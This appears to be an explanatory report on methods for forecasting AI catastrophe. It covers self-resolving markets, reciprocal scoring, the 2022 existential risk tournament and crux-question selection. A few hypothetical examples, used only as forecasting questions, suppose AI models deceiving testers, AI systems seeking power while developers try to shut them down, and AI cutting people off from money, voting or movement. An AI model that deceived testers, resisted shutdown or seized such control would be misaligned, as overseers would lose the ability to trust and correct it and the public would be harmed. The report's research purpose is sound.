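People who do well on the second question are not necessarily the best forecasters, so giving their first answers more weight may be a mistake. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people who were good at predicting others' answers in a 2022 tournament gave lower probabilities of extinction, and suggests that they may have understood the opposing arguments best. But if most of a group gives low probabilities, someone who also gives a low one and assumes that everyone agrees will predict the group well without understanding anyone's arguments.

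### A market that settles on its own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier report and state a new probability, which becomes the price. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so traders don't know whether they are last. If that probability is 1 in 50, the market lasts 50 reports on average. The organiser pays the last *k* traders a flat fee and pays each earlier trader according to how much they improved the price, judged against the final report instead of the true outcome.

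If the price was *q*₀, a trader moves it to *q*, and the final report is *r*, the trader earns

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged over yes and no using the final report as the probability of yes. The averaged score is the negative of the cross-entropy.

For example, suppose the price is 10% in a market on whether a developer's safety training would fail on a much more capable model. A trader runs a test that gives a warning 80% of the time if the answer is yes and 20% of the time if it is no. The test gives a warning, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, so the trader reports 31%. If the organiser pays $100 per unit of score, the trader earns $62 if the final report is 64%, loses $12 if it returns to 10%, and loses $22 if it falls to 3%. If 31% is the right estimate now, the final report should average 31%,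 so the trader expects to gain about $16, while leaving the price at 10% would earn nothing.

The flat fee at the end prevents traders from misleading whoever sets their pay. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a trader privately believes 49%, but other traders know that different evidence could have led this trader to 99%. The next trader has very little evidence and will mostly copy the report they see. Cross-entropy scores confident agreement higher than uncertain agreement, so if the next trader's report determined the score, an honest report would score about −0.69 and a false report of 99% about −0.06.

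A trader stops profiting from a lie when enough traders with their own evidence report between that trader and the final report, because their evidence outweighs the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a limit on the expected gap between the final report and a trader's honest estimate. If every trader's evidence is as reliable as the 80% test above, 21 later traders are enough to guarantee a gap of no more than one percentage point. If the evidence points the right way only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Evidence about AI catastrophe is probably closer to 60% reliable, and few companies have 149 people who each know something different about it.

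The proof also assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone agrees in advance on how likely the event is and what each piece of evidence would imply. People who disagree about AI risk often don't share one. When a model lies during a test, one researcher sees an early form of a dangerous tendency and another sees a badly designed test. Later traders can't tell from a price change what an earlier trader saw unless they know how that trader interprets evidence.

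The traders' evidence must also be independent once the true answer is given. Suppose three traders have read the same report of one warning, and each thinks no one else has. Their trades move the price from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%, although the evidence justifies only 31%. If the market settles near 88%, all three make money.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also warns that traders must not care about the outcome or influence it through their predictions, and that the final trader has a great deal of power because that one report determines everyone else's pay. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several reference reports or ending the market with a set of trusted traders.

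*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes a play-money market that settles by lottery. If the final price is 30%, holders of Yes have a 30% chance of winning. The paper argues that participants would share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the true answer were going to settle the market, though part of its argument is informal.

### Shared bias and private knowledge

Sempere (2022) objects in *Better scoring rules* that reciprocal scoring resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, so guessing others' taste matters more than their own taste. If both groups privately put the risk at 10% but each expects the other to say 2%, both will say 2% and everyone will win a prize.

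Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another, so their best guess at the other group's forecast is their own estimate of the true answer. This is plausible for elections and oil prices, where superforecasters have track records. Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe, and a forecaster may reasonably suspect that people who earned their reputations by predicting that little would change will predict the same here.

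The reply also doesn't address sincere mistakes. Two groups could both mistakenly believe that testing would expose a dangerous model, research the question carefully and agree closely. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between groups may reflect shared misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a silver standard and would trust them only where the scores have shown some value, for instance by predicting events that can be checked.

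The method used by Karger and colleagues can also suppress private knowledge. They support it with a model in which forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching the average forecast, and in which reporting one's own evidence is best. The model assumes that forecasters start without any shared view. Suppose instead that a public estimate of 10% deserves as much weight as each person's private evidence. An employee whose evidence points to 30% should believe 20%. But all the forecasters know that the others can see the 10%, so they lean towards it, and then lean further because they expect the others to do the same. If matching the average matters nine times as much to them as the truth, the employee's best report is about 12%. If only matching matters, the best report is 10%, which reflects none of the employee's private evidence.

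Lehmann describes the same effect in a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the article is harder to find and each person's chance is only 1%, the chance that they all miss it rises to 61%. Anyone who does find it must also persuade most of the group before the median moves.

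Some experienced forecasters do adjust their answers. After Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to compare COVID-19 policies, 12 of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at 15%.

Other methods try to reward private knowledge directly. In peer prediction, the organiser uses each person's answer to work out how likely a colleague is to give the same one, then scores that probability against the colleague's actual answer. The organiser must know what everyone believed beforehand. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes that requirement by asking people both for their own answer and for how common they expect each answer to be. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 25% of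 staff say that they have seen a model deceive a tester, and staff had predicted 10%, that answer earns a bonus even though most people gave a different one. The reasoning is that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. The method still requires participants to share a common prior, and the original version needs a large group.

### What the experiments have found

Experiments give these methods mixed support. In a 2014 test of peer prediction that Lehmann reviews, players soon learned to coordinate on whichever answers paid best, and people on a flat fee reported more honestly. The design favoured the flat fee, because the many repeated rounds made coordination easy and honesty took no effort. In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers have told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining why. Those tests show that telling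 people this makes them more honest, but can't show whether the scoring formula itself has any effect.

Recent results are more encouraging for methods that score people against a combined forecast. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found such scores competitive with ordinary scoring in data from a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions. Lehmann reports a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which this kind of scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than no incentive did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. Low-probability events are closer to catastrophe than temperatures are, but the researchers still needed outcomes to measure accuracy.

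Another 2025 experiment in Lehmann's review measured how much effort participants put into identifying which of two boxes the researchers had chosen. Participants could do unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the chosen box as evidence. Those who bet on the real answer did the most tasks, those who bet on their peers' answers did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest. In a separate study, a closely related market had no effect on honesty.

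*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* also applies the approach to AI forecasters. It scores each language model against other models' combined forecast, after moving that forecast closer to 0% or 100%. These scores correlate strongly with scores based on real outcomes. This is useful for ranking models quickly, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes about unprecedented events that ordinary questions would not reveal.

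Srinivasan and colleagues prove their results mathematically and say the most important next step is testing with real participants. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too thin to recommend any of these methods for business or policy, partly because participants often don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

### Two groups inside one company

An AI developer that split its staff into two groups would break several of the conditions. Both groups would have read the same internal reports and heard the same arguments from the same senior researchers. Karger and colleagues say that forecasters must not be able to guess the other group's answer from that group's reputation, but Anthropic employees, for example, could all settle on their chief executive's public figure of 25%. Friends in different groups could also discuss their answers.

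Staff also care about the result, so they have the same reasons to slant their answers as in an ordinary survey. A company usually most wants its forecasts to reflect confidential work, but a reciprocal prize discourages people from using anything that colleagues in the other group haven't seen.

The company could use outside forecasters as the reference group, which would reduce the influence of internal culture. But staff would then earn prizes for predicting what outsiders think, so the outsiders would need to see the same evidence and the staff's written arguments. Even then, the company would learn more about informed outside opinion than about its employees' own views.

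A version of shadowing suits the company's purpose better. Employees would anonymously state their own probability of a catastrophe and predict the median of their colleagues' answers. The company would score only the prediction, so nobody would have to hide a dissenting estimate to win the prize. If the median answer is 15% and the median prediction is 5%, staff are more worried than they think their colleagues are, which managers are unlikely to learn from meetings. People could still misstate their own probabilities, and the 15% could still be wrong.

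Some questions seem unanswerable only because answering them is expensive. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the organiser might not check the answer, as long as there is some chance of a check. A company could ask staff to predict what a thorough outside investigation would find in each of ten AI systems, choose one system at random, pay for that investigation and score everyone on the result. Staff would then have a reason to be honest about all ten, and someone who disagreed with everyone else could get the best score by being right.

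## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its first resolved questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large tournament about threats to humanity. Participants forecast both events a few years away and human extinction by 2100. If those who did best on the near-term questions had tended to agree about extinction, that would have been a reason to trust their extinction estimates. In 2025 the institute published its first analysis of accuracy and found that they did not tend to agree.

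### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Hadshar swaps these two numbers in a summary of the AI forecasts, but also lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so they must have been the group of 89. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Karger described the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more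 than five million words, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions with horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Every participant forecast the existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI test scores and the cost of the most expensive AI training run. The institute's total of 172 questions seems to count each date separately.

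The organisers can compare forecasts for dates up to 2030 with what happens. For later dates, they used the shadowing method that Karger and colleagues had proposed that March, scoring participants only on how well they predicted each other's answers.

Neither group was a random sample. Karger recalls that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were negligible, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern that AI could cause human extinction is common among effective altruists.

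### What the participants forecast

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. It defined AI extinction as AI driving humanity extinct or reducing the world's population below 5,000. The table gives the median probability in each group.

| Outcome | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
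| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, partly because killing almost everyone would be difficult. One team pointed out that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the number of survivors below which the question counts humanity as extinct. Someone who expects AI to destroy civilisation but leave remote tribes alive would therefore give extinction a low probability.

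Months of argument did little to close the gap. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger puts little weight on the change, because participants influenced one another and were reacting to the news. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

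How the organisers ask for very small probabilities may also affect the answers. The institute surveyed members of the public, whose median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten other events, some of them very rare, and their median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to small probabilities. Even so, it is hard to know how much of the gap between 0.0001% and 0.02% reflects different beliefs about AI.

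### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

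| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. In a typical row, the ratio between the two columns favours the experts by about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would raise that to about 65 to one, but only independent results would justify doing so. Even the experts thought each result less likely than not.

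The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, but there their forecasts were more accurate.

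Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The similarity between superforecasters and experts fits earlier research. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found few good studies, and in the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. *Long range subjective probability* notes that experts in Tetlock's earlier work struggled to beat people from other fields.

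Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. An AI developer that collects staff forecasts should therefore combine them and check whether the result is more accurate than extending the past trend.

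The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This doesn't show that they can forecast catastrophes. A formula that predicts no change gives every unprecedented disaster a probability of zero, so it scores perfectly on such questions until one occurs.

### Whose long-run forecasts to trust

The institute compared each participant's near-term accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had predicted in 2024 that the results would be "muddled".

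Skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to distant ones. Someone can forecast next year's test scores by studying recent trends. To estimate the chance of extinction, they also need a view on what advanced AI would aim to do, whether people would give it control of important systems, and how governments would respond. In the interview, Karger compared this problem to one in economics, where researchers have the data but still disagree about how much the internet contributed to growth over the past thirty years.

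People may also forecast differently when nobody will check their answers soon. Karger and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when embarrassing feedback was less likely. But someone who expects AI progress to start slowly and then accelerate would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, so this pattern doesn't prove bias.

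Another explanation is that the questions were poor proxies. The institute compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference between their near-term forecasts. An outcome that both groups consider equally likely isn't evidence for either group's view. If the worried participants had given some test result a 22% chance and the others 18%, seeing that result would shift the odds between their views by a factor of only 1.2. The accuracy scores also covered hydrogen prices and carbon capture, which have little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

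Even a much bigger surprise about AI would have left most of the disagreement in place. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

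The test may also have been too weak to detect a real link. With 169 people, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and with 30 AI experts, up to about 0.36. A score from 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which pushes correlations towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. The noise could well have been that large, because participants' results on the AI questions depended heavily on one surprise.

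These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for poor proxies is the most direct, because the two camps gave similar near-term forecasts. This explanation also matters most to a company writing questions for its staff. Asking many more questions would make the test more powerful, but would not help if worried and unworried employees gave the same answers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and concerned experts together to look for questions whose answers would change their minds.

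The experts' better results on AI are not enough reason to prefer their 3% estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' 0.38%. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* discounts the superforecasters' estimates because they date from before ChatGPT and because the superforecasters had earned their reputations on near-term political events. Those are good reasons to expect advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did. But by the superforecasters' own reasoning, AGI by 2070 raises the risk of extinction only to about 1%. To reach the experts' figure, someone must also believe that advanced AI is more dangerous than the superforecasters think, and the test scores provide little evidence about that.

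### The people who predicted others best

Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Hadshar considers it plausible that people who predict others well are also more accurate in general, which would be a reason to give their lower estimates more weight.

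The evidence for that is weak. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just have known what the others would say.

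The pattern could also come from people who assume that others agree with them. Among AI experts who assume this, one who puts the risk of extinction at 3% gets a much better reciprocal score than one who puts it at 20%, because the actual medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that strong believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts, as they would if they assumed others agreed with them.

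Unlike forecasters with high reciprocal scores, those who were accurate on the 38 resolved near-term questions did not give lower estimates of risk. They should have if high reciprocal scores reflected general forecasting skill and skilled forecasters saw less risk, although the test may have missed a modest effect.

### What the 2030 questions could show

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one. Because the question resolves on Bostrom's judgement alone, the answer also depends on what he counts as AGI.

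If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, that will provide almost no evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are right. It will favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a factor of only 1.003.

Other questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of US output from software and information services, and labour force participation in rich countries. These may be more informative than test scores, because the groups disagreed about AI's economic effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A sudden fall in labour force participation would support the experts' view of growth, although an economy can change quickly without a catastrophe.

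The 2030 results will also let the institute test whether the people who were most accurate on the early questions are more accurate than others on questions set eight years ahead. If they aren't, there will be little reason to trust them more about 2100. If they are, near-term skill will have proved useful over eight years, but the extinction forecasts cover 78 years. The institute plans a further comparison using the questions that resolve in 2050.

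## Choosing near-term questions by how much they would change minds

In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI made similar forecasts for the next few years, so the early results couldn't favour either camp. The organisers had chosen the questions themselves, with informal comments from experts. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran two studies on how to choose better ones. In one, researchers interviewed experts about what would change their minds and measured how much each answer would matter. In the other, they asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to spend eight weeks looking for cruxes, near-term events whose outcome would change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

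### From an interview to a question

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a person's current estimate of the target outcome's probability and splits in two at each event that might or might not happen. Each branch ends in the estimate the person would hold if events went that way. The target outcome was AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and 13 of the 21 experts put its probability above 10%.

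An interview lasted about an hour and usually went like this:

1. The interviewee gave a probability for the target outcome.
2. They listed events that could happen by 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise their estimate a lot.
3. They picked the best one, added detail, and said what their estimate would become if it happened.
4. They did the same for 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly strong warning signs.

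Anyone whose interview led to one of the highest-value questions would receive $1,000. Even with the 10% floor, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, which they later regretted.

Staff at the institute then turned these ideas into resolvable questions. One expert had described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important area of life, as if by a blacklist, and the authorities respond badly. For each idea, a writer drafted several versions and compared how well they kept the expert's meaning, how they might resolve wrongly, how easy they were to check and how much effort forecasters would need to answer them. Writers also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, because people learn little from an answer they already expect.

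The blacklist idea became a question called "administrative disempowerment". It resolves to yes if AI systems do at least one of these things in any one country by 2030:

- cut off at least 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money for a year, or domestic organisations from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
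- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict access to the internet, or to lawful parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from some kind of housing or employment for a year

The writers included real figures for comparison. For example, criminal convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans from voting, which is half the threshold in the question.

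The finished question is much easier to check than the original idea, but it leaves out the authorities' poor response, which was part of what worried the expert. It also covers events that have little to do with extinction. For example, the fourth condition might be met if social media companies used AI to estimate users' ages and shut out all children for three months. The published wording also doesn't specify who decides whether an AI system was responsible. On average, superforecasters gave a yes a 16% chance and experts gave it 37%, and some of that difference may come from how they read the question.

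### What an answer is worth

Suppose an employee of an AI developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that tests will reveal some dangerous behaviour by 2030. The employee would raise the estimate to 3% if the tests reveal it and lower it to 0.5% if they don't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

To measure how far an answer moves the employee, McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a change from a current estimate *p* to a new estimate *q*, it is

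KL(*q*‖*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the improvement in expected logarithmic score from reporting *q* instead of *p* when *q* is the right probability. It is zero if the estimate doesn't change. A yes is worth KL(3%‖1%) = 0.0132 to the employee, and a no is worth KL(0.5%‖1%) = 0.0015. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the employee thinks each answer is:

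0.2 × 0.0132 + 0.8 × 0.0015 = 0.0039.

That number means little without a maximum to compare it with. The most informative answer possible would tell the employee whether the catastrophe will happen. The employee expects such an answer to move them to 100% with probability 1% and to zero with probability 99%, so its value is

−0.01 ln(0.01) − 0.99 ln(0.99) = 0.0560,

which is the entropy of the employee's current belief, a standard measure of uncertainty. The test question is worth 0.0039/0.0560, or about 7% of the maximum. In other words, the employee expects the answer to remove about 7% of their uncertainty. Using the percentage makes it possible to compare people who start from very different estimates, since someone at 0.1% has much less uncertainty to remove than someone at 20%.

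The table compares three questions for the same employee.

| Chance of yes | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |

The second question could easily go either way, but neither answer would change the employee's mind much. The event in the third would be terrifying, but the employee almost certainly won't see it.

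In their 2022 plan for conditional trees, Karger and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Evidence Ratio. It is the absolute difference between a group's average estimate of the target outcome if the crux happens and its average if the crux doesn't, divided by the typical spread of estimates within the two cases. A small constant keeps the divisor above zero. If forecasters average 10% if the crux happens and 2% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 percentage points, the ratio is 8/3, or about 2.7. A question about whether the Red Sox win the World Series would score close to zero, because the answer would barely change the forecasters' estimates.

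The Evidence Ratio is high when an answer would distinguish two possible futures and forecasters would agree more within each. But the formula ignores how likely the crux is, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance could get the best score. Karger and colleagues warned question writers against such events, and value of information includes the event's probability in the calculation.

### How the questions scored

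The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, whose average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.25%, rated each question in about a minute. McCaslin et al. used these quick ratings, and those of five colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions from the interviews and rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts, whose average estimate was about 17%, rated a few questions each.

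The table shows the average share of the maximum value for some of the interview questions.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
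| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No highly capable AI system passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they found them eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). A popular Manifold question about whether AI would be able to make a good feature film on request had attracted 1,023 traders, but its informativeness score rounded to 0.00%, as did the score for a question about language models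 playing chess.

Platform users choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves, so their favourites were unlikely to do well on this measure. The interview questions had also been filtered. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues included two drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. The superforecasters rated these at 0.02% and 0.26%, within the popular questions' range of 0.00% to 0.28%. Some of the interview questions' advantage may therefore come from rating questions and discarding the weak ones, which an organiser could do without interviewing anyone.

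The interviews brought up subjects that existing questions had neglected. Alignment, which is whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, accounted for 20% of the topic labels in the interview set and 12% in a set of 265 existing questions. Harm caused by AI accounted for 20% and 7%. A researcher at the institute compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the existing questions and judged that the questions fully or mostly covered only two of those ideas.

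For the experts, questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 were more informative, averaging 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). An AI developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long to find out whether anyone has built an aligned system.

### How far to trust the scores

The average of 3.55% for administrative disempowerment comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Futures in which the event happens therefore accounted for half of their original estimate (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), which gave the question 25% of the maximum value for them. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum value, and three of them wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. The question about a million deaths also got its top score because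 of one person's strong opinion.

McCaslin and colleagues kept these answers in the averages because an unusual view in a group of eight may represent a real faction among forecasters. That is a reasonable way to avoid missing a good question, but a company that wants questions most of its staff would learn from should also look at the median. None of the differences between individual interview questions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the order of the table could easily change with another eight people.

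The results could also change when the same eight people rated the questions again. McCaslin and colleagues compared the superforecasters' quick ratings with the careful ones they gave two months later, and found a correlation of 0.03 for the 2030 questions (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.31). The person who rated administrative disempowerment at 25% had rated the same wording at 1.8% in the earlier round. Every superforecaster gave deep learning revenue a score of zero in the earlier round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the later one.

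Some of these changes are reasonable, because twenty minutes of thought should produce better ratings than one minute, and a few questions had been reworded. Ratings of the later questions were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.99. However, one person in each round gave the question about a million deaths an extreme rating, which can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Apart from the two top-scoring questions, the correlations in that set were only 0.1 to 0.4. An organiser who relies on one round of quick ratings will probably discard some good questions and keep some bad ones.

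The numbers behind the scores are also hard to produce, and forecasters often gave estimates that contradicted each other. For example, if someone gives a crux a 20% chance and says it would raise the risk to 10%, the overall risk must be at least 2%, so they can't also put it at 1%. The survey software flagged such errors and prompted people to revise, but it couldn't identify which of the three numbers was wrong.

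Seven of the superforecasters later worked through all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions. On average, they thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as they currently believed if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Between the main survey and this exercise, two of them roughly quadrupled their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. News in the intervening months or the exercise itself may have caused this. If it was the exercise, their original estimates were not a firm basis for calculating the value of a question.

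This method also has an incentive problem. An organiser can score the probability people gave for a crux once it resolves, but nobody can score the probabilities of extinction they gave if it resolved yes or no. The superforecasters received a fixed sum for completing the survey. Inside a company, an employee who wanted a certain test to go ahead could exaggerate how much its result would change their mind without penalty.

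### Writing questions automatically

McCaslin and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is how much labour it takes. Experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, and staff had to write dozens of questions that never reached the main survey. They suggest writing only one or two questions from each interview and giving some of the work to language models.

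Language models can already draft forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read a news story or a company forecast, search the web, propose questions and add resolution rules. Other agents reject questions that look trivial, ambiguous or hard to check. Starting from 2,500 texts, the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, which were due to resolve by the end of 2025.

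An experienced forecaster then checked 100 of the questions by hand and found three that should have been void. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound. They estimate that about 8% of the human-written questions on Metaculus are void. The AI agents made four mistakes in resolving the 100 checked questions, so they were right about 95% of the time.

These results show that AI systems can write clear questions about court cases, markets and diplomacy that resolve within three months. The agents checked whether each question was clear and difficult, but nobody measured how much its answer would change anyone's view of a larger issue. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and called about 17% trivial or uninteresting. An AI developer could use such a system to draft ten versions of the blacklist question in minutes and to look for loopholes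 like the one about children on social media. The developer would still need people to say what would worry them and to rate the drafts.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an adversarial collaboration, which is a different way of finding cruxes. People who disagree work together to understand each other's views and agree on what evidence would settle the matter. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended most of the concerned group.

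The target outcome was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Nobody could check in 2100 whether a collapse would last that long, but the method doesn't require anyone to, because it uses only people's beliefs about the target outcome.

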